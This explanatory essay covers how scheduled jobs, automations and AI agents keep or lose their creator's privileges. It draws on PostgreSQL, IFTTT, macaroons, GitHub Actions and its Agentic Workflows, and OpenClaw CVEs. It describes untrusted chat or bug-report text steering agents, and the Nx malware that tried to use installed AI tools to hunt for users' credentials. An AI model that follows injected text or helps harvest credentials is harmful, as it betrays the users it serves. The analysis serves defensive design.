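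The safe default still requires a powerful process, because the subscription owner must be able to switch to the role of every table owner. Similarly, the job runner pg_durable has a background worker that can connect to the database as any local role if the connection settings allow it, but it runs each user's commands on a separate connection for that user. Both designs depend on the powerful process using the right role every time.

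PostgreSQL rechecks the subscription owner's privileges for each transaction on the subscriber, but on the publisher it checks privileges only when the replication connection starts. A connection that stays open for weeks can therefore keep sending data after an administrator has withdrawn permission to read it. A scheduler that checked privileges only at the start of a long-running connection would likewise fail to keep later actions within current privileges.

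### Related flaws fixed in 2026

PostgreSQL's *Release 18.6* (2026), published in August, fixes several related flaws. PostgreSQL can save a query's plan and reuse it, and some plans depend on row-level security, which controls which rows a role may see. Before the fix for CVE-2026-14666, the server could keep using an old plan after someone changed a role's memberships or attributes, so a query could run under outdated access limits.

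Another flaw shows that running code as its owner can endanger the owner. The amcheck extension checks tables and indexes for damage and runs index expressions with the table owner's rights. Under CVE-2026-14673, a caller could change the search path so that the expression called the caller's own code, as Colin did to Dana. Only superusers can use amcheck by default, so the flaw mattered only where an administrator had let others use it.

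A third problem, CVE-2026-6469, concerned provenance. Altering a table sometimes made PostgreSQL rebuild the table's extended statistics, which help it plan queries, and whoever altered the table became the owner of the rebuilt objects. The fix keeps the original owner. A scheduler has the same flaw if it gives an edited job the editor's profile.

Backups can also carry code from one user to another. A plain-text backup is a script, and restoring it runs the script. CVE-2025-8714 allowed a malicious server to insert shell commands into the backup, which would then run on the computer of whoever restored it. The first fix still allowed the same attack because of an oversight, which version 18.6 corrects (CVE-2026-18408).

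### Access control based on execution history

PostgreSQL mostly handles these cases by choosing one role for each piece of work. In *Access Control based on Execution History*, Abadi and Fournet (2003) instead propose that a program's rights depend on all the code that has run so far. They designed the method for Java and Microsoft's .NET, where one program may combine trusted libraries with code from an unknown website.

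Those platforms used stack inspection, which limits an action to the rights shared by every function still on the call stack, the list of calls that haven't finished. This protects a trusted library from an untrusted caller, but not a trusted program from an untrusted function that has already returned, because the function is no longer on the stack.

Abadi and Fournet give each piece of code a fixed maximum, its static rights, usually based on where the code came from. The running program also has current rights. Whenever a piece of code runs, the system removes any current right that the code's static rights don't include. If C₀ is the initial set of current rights and B₁ to Bₙ are the static rights of the code that has run, then, unless trusted code restores something,

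Cₙ = C₀ ∩ B₁ ∩ B₂ ∩ … ∩ Bₙ

Trusted code can restore rights in two ways, but never beyond its own static rights. Grant adds rights for one block of code and removes them afterwards. Accept restores rights lost while running less trusted code, and the programmer should check that code's results first. These explicit steps resemble re-authorization and give an auditor specific points in the code to inspect.

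One of their examples closely resembles a scheduled job. An untrusted applet creates a Task object containing the name of a password file, then returns the object and finishes. A trusted program later calls the object's Start function, which deletes the named file. Stack inspection allows the deletion because the applet has left the stack. The history-based system blocks it. The applet had no right to delete files, so the program lost that right when the applet ran.

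The method would also have stopped the attack on PostgreSQL's maintenance commands. The attacker's trigger function would have had at most the attacker's own rights, so running it at commit would have removed the superuser's privileges. However, after running any of Colin's code, Dana's session would stay restricted until trusted code restored her rights. Pistoia, Banerjee and Naumann make the general criticism that history-based control is safe but may stop authorized code from running. Adding it to an existing system is also difficult. In the PostgreSQL discussion *sandboxing untrusted code*, one developer expected a complete patch that passed provenance through the chain of calls to be large and hard to verify.

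Abadi and Fournet keep the current rights in a variable of the running thread or process, so a scheduled run in a new process would lose them, just as it would lose the narrowing in Assuncao's design. But they mention that an object could store a private copy of the current rights when a program creates it and check that copy later. A Task object that did this would have something close to a creation profile.

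The two approaches would still give different results. If the owner's job runs a script that a guest wrote, a creation profile lets the job keep all the tools the owner stored for it, while the history-based method limits the job's rights to those the guest's script may have. If a guest's harmless script runs first and the owner's job follows in the same process, the history-based method may needlessly remove the job's email access, which the creation profile would keep.

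Abadi and Fournet's method tracks which code has run, but not where data came from. They call it a pragmatic approximation to information-flow control, which also tracks data. If an agent used this method, reading a guest's chat message wouldn't reduce the current rights, because the message is data, even though it might steer the model as effectively as a script could.

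## IFTTT and similar services: one token for each rule

PostgreSQL keeps a deferred trigger, the role it runs as and the table on one server, but a trigger-action service has to act across several companies. IFTTT, short for "If This Then That", lets a user write a rule such as "if the smoke alarm goes off, turn off the oven", even when different companies run the alarm and the oven. The rule is an automation, usually with one trigger and one action. IFTTT stores and runs it on its own servers, so it works while the user's phone is off.

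To turn off the oven, IFTTT needs permission from the oven's maker. Most services grant permission through OAuth, a standard that lets one service use an account on another without knowing the password. According to IFTTT, the user usually grants access when first enabling a rule that needs the service. The user logs in on the maker's own page and approves the request, and the maker sends IFTTT an access token, a string that IFTTT attaches to every later call. The token's scope determines which functions it can be used for, and anyone who holds the token can use it.

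A user's permission remains in effect after their visit ends. IFTTT also supports refresh tokens, which it can exchange for new access tokens. It asks developers not to cancel an old refresh token immediately, in case the replacement is lost in transit. IFTTT explains that rules run in the background, which makes it difficult to reach users and ask them to log in again. A rule can therefore keep working for months without its creator's involvement.

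The token belongs to the user's account and isn't tied to a particular rule, so the request and the authority are separate, as in the office scheduler. An attacker who broke into IFTTT could ignore the rules and use the tokens directly.

### What the tokens allowed

In *Decoupled-IFTTT*, Fernandes, Rahmati and colleagues (2017) measured how far IFTTT's tokens exceeded what its rules needed, and distinguished two kinds of over-privilege. First, a token covered every trigger and action in a channel, as IFTTT then called its connection to a service, even if a user's rules needed only one. Channels had 3.5 triggers and two actions on average. Second, a token could give access to functions of the service that none of the channel's triggers or actions used.

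The second kind was hard to measure because IFTTT keeps its code and tokens private. For many services, the researchers registered their own application, requested the same scope as IFTTT and tried the service's functions with the resulting token. They then repeated the calls with a deliberately damaged token and compared the error messages. The comparison showed whether the valid token had passed the permission check, even when the call failed because of a made-up argument.

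IFTTT had 297 channels in April 2016. The team could measure 69 of them and tested 24, which had 941 functions in all. Eighteen of the 24 (75%) had the second kind of over-privilege. About two-thirds of the functions that the tokens gave access to in the sample supported no trigger or action. The sample consisted of eight popular channels and the 16 measurable ones that controlled physical devices, so the 75% can't be applied to IFTTT as a whole. It is a lower bound for those 24 channels because the researchers were conservative about calling a function unnecessary.

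Users had little control over this. The team recorded the approval screens of 128 services, and 122 of them only let users accept everything or refuse.

*Decentralized Action Integrity for Trigger-Action IoT Platforms* (Fernandes, Rahmati and colleagues, 2018), the conference version of the work, leaves out these percentages and describes three over-privileged channels. IFTTT considered file deletion on Google Drive too risky to offer, yet a token with the channel's scope could delete a user's files. The channel for MyFox, a home security system, could arm and disarm the alarm, but its token could also stop the cameras recording and turn on the heaters. All seven platforms in a brief survey relied on OAuth, so the authors think the problem is general, though they tested tokens only for IFTTT.

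They trace it partly to services that offer only broad scopes and partly to convenience, because with a separate token for each rule, the user would normally have to log in and give approval again for each new rule.

### Tying a token to one rule

Fernandes and colleagues designed a system, the Decentralized Trigger-Action Platform (DTAP), that issues a token for each rule without the extra approvals. They assume that an attacker controls the platform but not the online services or the user's phone. An app on the phone, written by someone other than the platform's operator, takes over the job of creating rules. Their example is a rule that emails each new item on a shopping list to a fixed address. The set-up has four steps:

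1. The user connects the list service and the email service through the app, approving each once. Each service gives the app a transfer token, or XToken, which the app can exchange for narrower tokens without asking again.
2. The user picks the trigger and the action. The app treats this choice as approval and requests a rule-specific token from each service.
3. The app tells the email service which trigger, action and arguments the rule uses, and which user of the list service it concerns. It also passes on the list service's certificate, which contains the key for checking that service's signatures. The email service stores all this with the token it issues.
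4. The app uploads the rule and the two rule-specific tokens to the platform. The XTokens stay on the phone.

When the user adds an item, the list service sends the platform a signed message containing the item, the time, a validity period, the trigger's name and the user's ID. The platform forwards the message to the email service with the rule-specific token and a request to send the email.

The email service then makes its own check. It confirms that the token exists and the signature is genuine, and that the trigger and user match its record. The message must be recent and must carry a later time than the last one from the list service, which stops the platform from using it twice. Finally, the function and arguments in the request must match those the app supplied at set-up. (The paper prints the test for recency backwards, so that only expired messages would pass, but its explanation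 makes the intention clear.)

Some services don't send event notifications, so the platform has to poll them. If a rule is meant to act when the temperature passes 80 degrees, a dishonest platform could obtain a signed reading of 60 and trigger the action anyway. DTAP therefore lets the app store the condition with the action token, and the action service checks the condition against the signed reading.

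A rule-specific token is close to a creation profile that contains a single call. The email service enforces the limit, so the limit holds even if the platform loses or alters its own records. Deleting a rule lowers the live ceiling, because the app sends the services a request to cancel the rule's tokens.

DTAP assumes that people automate their own accounts, so it has no equivalent of the guest in the office. It could probably support one, because a service may let the user choose which functions an XToken covers, and the app can't get a rule-specific token for any others. If the owner gave the group chat an XToken that covered only the calendar and the chat, no job created there could get a token for email.

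### The cost, and what an attacker can still do

The checks added less than 15 milliseconds to each run. Throughput was 2.5% lower than that of a basic imitation of IFTTT built for comparison (94.03 requests a second against 96.46). The standard deviations were 8.48 and 5.74 over three runs, so the true drop could be nearly zero or several times larger. Either way, the slowdown seems small for rules that send emails or turn appliances on or off.

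An attacker who controls the platform can still read and record the data that passes through it, refuse to run rules, or run a rule when its trigger really occurs, as the user asked. The ability to run rules matters more if outsiders can cause the trigger. For example, if a rule responds to incoming email, anyone who knows the address can start it, and the signed proof will be genuine.

The larger obstacle is adoption. Zapier, another trigger-action platform, carried the prototype's signed messages without changes to its cloud service, but every online service would have to issue the new tokens and make the checks. An accompanying library reduces this to one added line of code for each protected function, though each company still has to decide to add it. Six years later, *Architecting Trigger-Action Platforms for Security, Performance and Functionality* (2024) still described existing platforms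 as requiring users' complete trust.

### Macaroons: restrictions that a holder can add but not remove

In DTAP, the app must ask the service for each narrower token. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes a credential that its holder can narrow without contacting anyone. A macaroon contains an identifier, a list of restrictions called caveats, and a signature.

The signature comes from HMAC, a function that turns a secret key and a message into a short value. Someone without the key can't compute the value or recover the key from it. The service that issues the macaroon applies HMAC to the identifier with its own secret key. Each new caveat then goes through HMAC with the previous signature as the key.

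Suppose the office's calendar service issues a macaroon with identifier n, using a secret key K. When the guest creates the morning job, the host adds three restrictions:

s₀ = HMAC(K, n)

s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "operation = read")

s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "calendar = meetings")

s₃ = HMAC(s₂, "date ≤ 31 December")

The host stores n, the three caveats and s₃ with the job. When the job tries to read the meetings calendar on 5 November, the calendar service recomputes the chain from K. The result matches s₃, which shows that the list of caveats is intact, and the service then checks that the request satisfies all three.

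Suppose a thief has stolen the job's record and wants to keep using it in January. Removing the date caveat would require the signature s₂, but the thief has only s₃ and can't compute s₂ from it. Deleting the second caveat also fails, because the service would then compute a final signature different from s₃. The thief can use s₃ to add a caveat such as "operation = write", but this gains nothing, because no request can satisfy both that caveat and the first. Each caveat intersects the permitted calls with another set, as in the formula for the effective profile.

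A caveat can also require a fresh proof from another service. For example, the calendar service might require a statement, valid for a few minutes, that the owner still allows the job. This would keep the limit on the job's privileges current without changing the stored macaroon. The same mechanism could probably carry DTAP's proof that a trigger occurred. Birgisson and colleagues suggest issuing OAuth tokens themselves as macaroons.

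The narrowed macaroon limits the scheduler only if the scheduler can't also reach the original one with signature s₀, which still grants full access. An old macaroon can also grant more access when the service adds a new function. Birgisson and colleagues give the example of a read-only storage service that later adds a delete operation, which existing macaroons might allow if they don't restrict operations. They suggest that the service refuse deletion to old macaroons, or that each macaroon specify the version of the service it covers.

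Only the issuing service can verify an ordinary macaroon, because verification requires K. A public-key version avoids this limit but is much slower. In the paper's tests, one HMAC took 2.8 microseconds, while one signature with RSA, a common public-key method, took 458 microseconds. Madden (2024) gives the lack of a standard as a reason not to use macaroons.

### Limiting the data a rule receives

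A platform with perfectly narrow tokens may still receive more data than a rule needs. *Practical Data Access Minimization in Trigger-Action Platforms* (Chen, Alhanahnah and colleagues, 2022) addresses this with a system called minTAP. In one example, a rule posts a Slack message when an email arrives from the user's bank between nine and five. The Slack message contains only the sender and subject, but the email service also sends IFTTT the body, and it sends all this data at night too.

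When the user creates the rule, minTAP's browser extension works out from the rule itself which fields can affect the result. It signs that list along with the rule's trigger settings and stores both with the rule at IFTTT. When the rule runs, IFTTT has to send them to the email service, which checks the signature and blanks out every field not on the list. If IFTTT alters the list, the signature no longer matches and the service refuses the request. The signature also stops IFTTT from using its token for anything except the triggers the user chose.

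The email service can apply the limit in two ways. The static method keeps every field that the rule mentions. The dynamic method also runs a modified copy of the rule's code, if any, on the actual email in a sandbox. If the code would skip the action, as the bank rule does at night, the service sends no email data.

Chen and colleagues collected 59,009 public IFTTT rules, of which 34,419 used private data such as emails or locations. The median of these rules left four of the fields it received unused. The researchers classed about 60% of the unused fields as highly sensitive, based on the fields' names. Only 376 of these rules contained code, but 84% of those could skip their action and so could benefit from the dynamic method.

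The static method added 0.45 milliseconds to a request and reduced the email service's throughput by less than 20%. The dynamic method added 5.5 milliseconds and reduced throughput by less than 50%. minTAP requires changes to each service that supplies data, but not to IFTTT. All of a user's rules for a service must use minTAP, because a single ordinary rule would give IFTTT an unrestricted token.

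A platform running minTAP can still read the fields that a rule uses. *Data Privacy in Trigger-Action Systems* (2020) proposes a platform that computes on encrypted data instead. According to Chen and colleagues, this design requires extensive changes to the platform and supports less of the code that users write.

### When a model chooses the action

In all these designs, someone decides the action before the trigger occurs, whereas a scheduled prompt leaves part of that decision to a model at execution. None of these studies tested an agent, so any claim about how well the designs would transfer to agents is an inference.

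Proof that the trigger occurred should transfer fairly easily to agents. A mail server can sign a statement that a message arrived, whatever the model does next. But DTAP's proofs last a few hundred milliseconds and support a single call, while an agent may work for minutes and use the same tool several times. A service could accept older proofs and repeated calls, but an attacker with the token could then repeat calls too. The service would also need to limit the number of calls per trigger.

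The check on the action becomes weaker. For the guest's morning job, the chat service could still require that the message go to the group, because the guest chose the group when creating the job. But the service has no stored text to compare the message with, since the model writes it at seven, so the strongest available guarantee is that the job stays within its creation profile. The calendar service's signature wouldn't help, because it covers the original entries and not the model's summary of them.

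Macaroons need little adaptation, since their caveats restrict each call no matter who chose it. The host could also add a caveat during a run, for example after the agent reads a stranger's message, as long as the run cannot access the earlier macaroon.

minTAP is harder to adapt, because a prompt doesn't reveal which data it needs. If a user asks for a warning about anything important from the bank, the model may have to read the whole email to decide what is important. Someone would have to choose the data when creating the job and might leave out something useful. The choice is easier for the guest's job. The calendar service could send only the titles and times of meetings that the owner hasn't marked as private, which would keep the private ones out of the group chat.

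## GitHub Actions: later workflows that hold more rights

GitHub hosts software projects and runs their automations through its service GitHub Actions. A project keeps its code in a repository, along with a workflow file for each automation. This file specifies the events that start the workflow, such as a code change or a time of day, and lists one or more jobs. Unlike an IFTTT rule, a job can run any program.

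GitHub gives each job a temporary credential, the GITHUB_TOKEN, for reading or changing the repository. The workflow file can limit this token in a `permissions` section. For example, `contents: read` lets a job read the code, and `issues: write` lets it edit issues, which are entries in the project's list of bugs and requests. Without a `permissions` section, the token gets the repository's default permissions. A job may also receive secrets, such as stored passwords and keys for other services.

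The `permissions` section resembles a creation profile because it is stored with the instructions and the repository's history records who changed it. If a workflow omits the section, its token gets the permissions in the repository's current setting, so a later change to that setting can give an old workflow more rights.

### Why some workflows gain rights

Anyone can propose a change to a public project by copying the repository to their own account (a fork), editing the copy and opening a pull request, which is a request to merge the edits. Maintainers usually want to test the new code before they read it, which means running a stranger's program. When a `pull_request` event from a fork starts a workflow, GitHub therefore normally gives the workflow a read-only token and withholds the project's secrets.

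That token can't post the test results as a comment. For such cases, GitHub (2020) introduced the `workflow_run` event, which starts a second workflow when the first one starts or finishes. The second workflow always comes from the default branch (the project's main version of the code) and can use secrets and a token with write access. In GitHub's example, it analyses files that the test run produced and comments on the pull request.

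The `pull_request_target` event needs only one workflow. According to The Hacker News (2026), that workflow starts without manual approval when someone opens or updates a pull request, and its job may receive secrets and a write token. Some checks need these, such as a test coverage report that depends on a private package registry.

With either event, an outsider can start a job that has more rights than the outsider does. Harness's rule for manual runs would forbid this. The creation rule allows it because a maintainer with write access approved the workflow, and the job stays within that maintainer's profile whoever starts it. The job's safety depends on how much the outsider can control while it runs.

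### How outside content takes over the later job

The outsider may supply code that the workflow runs. `pull_request_target` doesn't fetch the fork's code by itself, but a maintainer may add a step that does. The security company Socket notes that the scripts, tests and build commands can then come from the attacker even though the workflow file comes from a trusted branch. Even installing the project's dependencies may run the attacker's code. Developers call this a "pwn request". A scheduled job that stores only a script's path has the same weakness.

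A pull request's title alone can inject commands if a workflow inserts it into a shell command. Splitting the work with `workflow_run` doesn't remove the problem either. The outsider's code runs in the test job and can write anything into the result files, so the second job is safe only if it treats those files as data and never runs them.

### The Nx compromise

In August 2025, attackers used a pull request's title to reach the publishing credentials of Nx, a set of build tools installed about six million times a week. Strumpflohner's *S1ngularity* is the maintainers' post-mortem, and OSV's *Malicious code in nx (npm)* reproduces their security advisory with a timeline.

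One Nx workflow checked pull request titles and ran on `pull_request_target`. It had no secrets, but its token could write to the repository. GitHub had made read-only tokens the default for new repositories in February 2023, but the Nx repository still had the older setting. A second workflow published releases and held a token for npm, the public registry from which developers install JavaScript packages. Outsiders weren't supposed to be able to start this second workflow.

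The maintainers added the title check on 21 August. Someone pointed out the flaw on X that evening, and the team removed the workflow from the main branch the next afternoon, about 23 hours after adding it. An older branch still contained it, and at that time `pull_request_target` used the workflow file from whichever branch the pull request was aimed at. The attack then went as follows:

1. On 24 August, the attacker opened a pull request against an outdated branch, with shell commands in the title.
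2. The title check ran the commands, which gave the attacker its write token.
3. The attacker used that token to create a branch with a malicious script in place of a legitimate one, and then started the publishing workflow on that branch.
4. The publishing workflow ran the script, which sent the npm token to the attacker.
5. On 26 August, the attacker used the npm token to publish malicious packages directly to the registry.

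The main branch had protection against direct writes, but this didn't help because the publishing workflow could run from another branch.

The maintainers had considered the title check's secrets and found none, but `pull_request_target` always provides the built-in token as well, as the consultancy Xebia points out. Here the token could start a workflow that did have a secret. The induction for chains of automations doesn't cover this step, because the title check started an existing workflow instead of creating one. Harness's rule would have covered it by limiting the publishing job to its caller's rights. A looser rule that lets callers choose when a job runs would also have worked, but only if it stopped them from choosing the branch, because the choice of branch let the attacker choose the script.

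The malicious packages remained available for about four hours. They searched users' computers for credentials and posted any credentials they found in public repositories under the victims' accounts. They also tried to use installed AI tools, such as Claude and Gemini, in the search. Some victims had never chosen to install Nx. The Nx Console editor extension downloaded the latest version of Nx whenever it checked the version number, so opening the editor could be enough to compromise a computer.

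Normal Nx releases carried a signed record of where they were built. The malicious ones lacked it, so the maintainers knew they hadn't come from the project's own release process. But npm installed them anyway, because it didn't require the record. Likewise, an automation's provenance helps an investigator afterwards, but it doesn't prevent anything unless the host checks it before acting.

The team replaced npm tokens with npm's Trusted Publisher system, which ties releases to the project's publishing workflow. A person must now approve each release with a second login factor. A team member must also approve workflows that outside contributors trigger. Strumpflohner says the team's critical mistake was that anyone who got into the trusted repository could publish to npm.

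### GitHub's changes since the attack

According to GitHub's *Actions pull_request_target and environment branch protections changes* (2025), from 8 December 2025 `pull_request_target` always takes the workflow from the default branch. Removing a faulty workflow file there therefore also prevents outsiders from exploiting copies left on old branches. GitHub also changed how it protects environments, which are groups of secrets with rules about which branches may use them. It now checks these rules against the branch or merge reference that the job runs on, instead of the pull request's own branch, whose name an outsider can choose.

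GitHub also changed checkout, the standard step for fetching code. Version 7, released in June (GitHub, 2026), will not fetch a fork's pull request in `pull_request_target` workflows, or in `workflow_run` workflows that follow a pull request event. GitHub scheduled the same change to older supported versions for 16 July, except where a project had pinned an exact version, and the newsletter Main Branch later described it as in force. A workflow can still fetch the code with its own commands, or fetch untrusted code from an unrelated repository. The change also doesn't cover other events, such as a comment on an issue. Anyone who needs the old behaviour can set an option called `allow-unsafe-pr-checkout`, a name GitHub chose so that reviewers would notice it.

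GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026) addresses a less visible route, through the shared cache where workflows save files so that later runs don't have to download or build them again. Previously, a workflow that an outsider could influence was able to write to the default branch's cache, and a scheduled workflow with production secrets might later restore those files and run them. The outsider would then have affected the scheduled job without editing it, starting it or appearing in its record. GitHub now gives workflows that outsiders can influence read-only access to that cache. Projects that relied on those workflows to save files there need a separate, trusted workflow to do it.

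The December change would have blocked the attack of 24 August, but not one made during the 23 hours when the faulty workflow was on the main branch. The checkout change wouldn't have helped in either case, because the commands were in the title. A read-only token for the title check would probably have stopped the attacker at the third step, and the maintainers could have set this themselves with one line.

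### Safe outputs: an agent asks and another job writes

An agent makes the problem harder because a bug report can steer it without containing any shell syntax. GitHub Agentic Workflows compiles maintainers' plain-language instructions into an Actions workflow that runs a coding agent. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) assumes that the agent will try to read and write things it shouldn't, and will misuse the channels it is given.

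Suppose a project uses an agent to read each new bug report and reply once. The workflow author gives the agent's job read access and lists one comment under `safe-outputs`. To reply, the agent calls a tool that only writes the request to a file. After the agent finishes, GitHub's software filters the requests by type and number, removes secrets and unwanted content such as certain links, and scans the proposed changes for threats. A separate job with permission to comment then posts the reply.

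The two jobs are separate because, by default, everything in a GitHub Actions job shares the same access. An agent in the same job as a write token might find the token in a configuration file. GitHub also keeps the agent's credentials for the model service in a separate container.

GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026) requires each write job to have only the permissions its operations need. By default, a comment the agent requests goes to the issue that started the run, and the write job takes that issue's number from the event, not from the agent. The agent can choose another issue only if the workflow's author allows any target. A request that fails a check is rejected.

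The specification extends the separation to files that agents keep between runs. It defines four trust levels for runs, from "merged" down to "none", and stores each level's files on a separate branch. This is meant to stop a run that has read a stranger's text from leaving instructions for a more trusted run. The read-only cache serves a similar purpose for ordinary workflows.

Agentic Workflows entered public preview in June 2026, and its specification was still a working draft at the start of October. *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that it became generally available on 28 October. Workflow authors can require a person's review before a write job runs. GitHub hasn't published adoption figures since the release.

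### When a later step may have more rights

Under a strict form of monotonicity, no job could have more rights than the job that passed it its input. Safe outputs breaks this rule, and so does any `workflow_run` job that comments on test results from a fork.

The rule for automations is less strict. Let A be what the agent's job can read, and let D be the set of write requests that the author has listed, including the limits on their number and target. The agent can bring about at most A ∪ D. If the author held all of those rights when creating the workflow, then

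A ∪ D ⊆ P

and A ∪ D can serve as the creation profile S. The write job's token may allow much more than D, such as editing every issue in the project, but the agent never holds that token. On this reading, the agent's privileges don't grow between creation and execution. The write job is the part of the host that enforces the limits on arguments, and the claim holds only as long as its checks work.

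GitHub's specification justifies this arrangement by comparing it with three alternatives. Agents that can never write can only give advice, requiring a person to approve every action creates a bottleneck, and giving the agent a broad token is too risky. Dana's salary function in PostgreSQL, which gives Colin only one number, has a similar justification.

Sceptics can point out that the limits depend on each workflow's author. InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) notes that the protections don't cover write permissions granted directly or custom jobs the author adds. According to the specification, an agent may still produce plausible but inappropriate content within its limits.

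A short list of permitted requests can also allow more than it seems to. Opening a pull request is a single request, but the pull request can contain any code. Once a maintainer merges it, that code may run in workflows with access to secrets. It is then the merge that grants the privilege, and its safety depends on how carefully the maintainer reads the code.

The extra rights seem acceptable when someone who holds them has listed the permitted requests in advance, and when the earlier job can't change the later job's code or settings. The author should also be willing to accept the worst content that could pass the checks. A single comment on a bug report usually meets this standard, because a bad comment is easy to delete. The Nx publishing workflow failed it because its caller could replace the script. Even with that fixed, a package release would be a poor candidate for full automation,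 because a format check can't distinguish a good release from a malicious one, and thousands of people may install a malicious one before anyone notices. The manual approval that Nx added is the kind of bottleneck GitHub's specification warns about, but the delay is probably worth it for a release.

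## OpenClaw: scheduled jobs that regained denied tools

OpenClaw is a personal assistant that people use through chat apps. Someone can schedule a job by asking the agent, so the software has to determine what the job may do, whereas a GitHub workflow takes its permissions from a file that a maintainer wrote. In the summer of 2026, OpenClaw disclosed nearly the same failure as the one in the office example.

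According to the history collected by Willison (2026), OpenClaw began in November 2025 as a tool for sending and answering WhatsApp messages and took its present name on 30 January 2026.

### The Gateway and its callers

OpenClaw's central program, the Gateway, connects the agent to services such as Telegram and Slack. According to OpenClaw's *How automations work*, the scheduler runs inside the Gateway process, not inside the model. The Gateway saves scheduled jobs in a database, so they survive a restart.

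Callers have different rights. Owners are people whose chat accounts are on the Gateway's owner list. Administrators use a browser interface, the Control UI, and hold the `operator.admin` permission. A program can connect with the weaker `operator.write` permission. Guests may be able to message the agent in a shared chat. Outside services can start a run through a webhook, a web address that receives a message when something happens elsewhere.

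*Skills & Tools*, a third-party guide, lists `cron`, the scheduling tool, among OpenClaw's owner-only tools. This restriction can confuse even the person who installed the software. In Codi-E Blog's *Debugging an Owner-Only Tool Policy in OpenClaw*, the scheduler was running, but the agent got "Tool cron not found" every time it tried to schedule something. The author tried five wrong fixes before finding the right setting.

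An agent can also hand work to sub-agents. According to OpenClaw's *Tool policy*, OpenClaw always removes the scheduling tool from sub-agents, even if an allow list permits it. This prevents a sub-agent from using the tool to start a chain of automations, and it is simpler than working out what each child job should inherit.

### How a request gets its tools

OpenClaw filters the agent's tools for each turn, which consists of one request and the agent's work on it. A profile such as `minimal`, `coding` or `messaging` sets the starting list. Without a profile, OpenClaw's core tools start unfiltered. Further settings allow or deny tools for a particular agent, model provider or sender. The sender rules apply to whoever made the current request, and are meant as an extra defence behind the controls on who can reach the agent.

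*Skills & Tools* gives the calculation in a simplified form:

effective tools = (profile ∩ agent's allow list) − agent's deny list − request's deny list

The last term is the one a scheduler can easily lose. Let B be the tools that remain after the agent's own settings, and let N be the tools denied for this particular request. The live turn has B − N. In the office, B is the owner's full profile O, and N contains email and the shell:

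B − N = O − {send email, run shell commands} = G

A scheduled run is a new request. If the host hasn't saved N, the run gets all of B, and the job gains

B ∩ N = {send email, run shell commands}

These are the same tools the host had denied. The agent's own settings may have worked as intended, since they are still in place the next morning, but the host's denial applied only to the original request and expired when that request ended.

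### What an isolated run resets and keeps

An OpenClaw job can run in the agent's main session, in the conversation where someone created it, in a named session that continues from run to run, or in isolation. Each isolated run starts with a new transcript. According to OpenClaw's *Cron*, it also resets channel and group routing, the policy for sending and queuing messages, elevation (extra rights switched on for a session), the request's origin, and any link to an external agent runtime. It can keep harmless preferences, such as how much detail to show, and a model or login that the user explicitly chose.

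Resetting elevation is good for security, because a job shouldn't keep extra rights that someone switched on for one conversation. Resetting the origin is riskier, because a rule that denies the shell to a particular guest can't apply to a run that no longer has a sender. An isolated run therefore needs a separate record of the creator's restrictions, or the reset may remove those restrictions along with the extra rights.

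### The fault: CVE-2026-62202

From version 2026.6.1 until the fix in 2026.6.9, lower-trust callers could use isolated scheduled jobs to regain execution tools that OpenClaw had denied them. Execution tools, such as the shell in the office example, run commands on a computer. OSV's *CVE-2026-62202* (2026), published on 17 July, classifies the fault as incorrect authorization. VulnCheck's *OpenClaw 2026.6.1 < 2026.6.9 Privilege Escalation via Cron* credits the researcher Dongyoon with discovering it. The project's own advisory is GHSA-mm9g-83wh-mhwj.

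The scheduler failed to carry over the ban on execution tools, so scheduled jobs regained them without the scheduler granting the caller anything new. The reset of the request's origin could explain the loss, but this is a guess because the CVE description doesn't identify the layer that failed.

The repair was probably "preserve scheduled turn tool policy", a change that OpenClaw's *Changelog* lists under version 2026.6.9. Its title and version both fit the fault. If this is the right change, OpenClaw carried the restriction forward, as the rule requires, instead of forbidding isolated jobs. The change was one of 422 merged for that release and is missing from the changelog's summary of security fixes, so an administrator who read only the summary would have had little reason to update quickly.

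VulnCheck scores the fault 7.7 out of 10 on the current severity scale, and INCIBE's *CVE-2026-62202* (2026) lists a score of 8.8 on the older one. According to the detailed ratings, an attacker needs some limited access beforehand and some condition in the target's set-up, but doesn't need anyone else to act. The description refers to "misconfigured input paths", so an assistant that only its owner could reach was probably not exposed.

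### Related faults in the same year

OpenClaw failed to preserve a caller's limits in other places too. OSV's *GHSA-jr6x-2q95-fh2g* (2026) describes a fault (CVE-2026-32051) that let a caller with only `operator.write` reach the owner-only scheduling and Gateway tools through an agent. The agent was a confused deputy because it could use tools that its caller couldn't.

A similar fault affected new sessions. According to OffSeq's *GHSA-qh2f-99mv-mrcf*, when a caller started a session through the built-in connection for MCP tools, the list of denied execution tools could fail to reach it, which let the session run more commands than it should. This kind of failure can happen whenever one piece of work starts another and the software has to copy the restrictions across, even when, as here, no scheduled delay is involved.

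OSV's *CVE-2026-44999* (2026) reports that when a webhook started an isolated job, OpenClaw recorded the job's output as a trusted system event, although an outsider might have influenced it. An agent that later read the event could mistake the outsider's instructions for the system's. The advisory text reproduced by Corgea rates the flaw as low severity and states that it didn't directly bypass tool policy or sandboxing. A creation profile wouldn't have prevented the flaw, because the job's tools never changed.

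| Fault | Caller | Lost restriction | Repair | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-32051 | Programs or people with `operator.write` | Owner-only limit on scheduling and Gateway tools | Agent runs enforce the limit consistently | 2026.3.1 |
| CVE-2026-44999 | Outside services that start a job by webhook | "Untrusted" label on the job's output | The delivery code passes the label on | 2026.4.20 |
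| GHSA-qh2f-99mv-mrcf | Callers who can start a session by the affected route | Ban on execution tools | Patch, with access limited to trusted operators as a further precaution | 2026.5.12 |
| CVE-2026-62202 | Lower-trust callers using isolated jobs | Ban on execution tools | Probably the change that preserves a scheduled turn's tool policy | 2026.6.9 |

In all four cases, OpenClaw had a restriction that one route through the software failed to apply. The repairs closed those routes one at a time. Relying on each part of a program to pass restrictions on is a weakness, because a developer who adds a new route can forget to do it. Cybersecurity Help's *Improper access control in OpenClaw* (2026) reports another case, from May, in which a remote user could reach owner-only MCP tools.

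### What advisories can show

An advisory is good evidence that a fault existed and was fixed, but not of how much harm it did. A severity score estimates what an attacker could achieve under stated conditions, not how many attacks took place. In NixOS's *CVE-2026-62202*, the field for how far anyone has developed or used an exploit reads "Not Defined", which doesn't rule out attacks. A guest's scheduled job that ran a command might look like any other job in the log, and the guest might not have known that the command should have failed.

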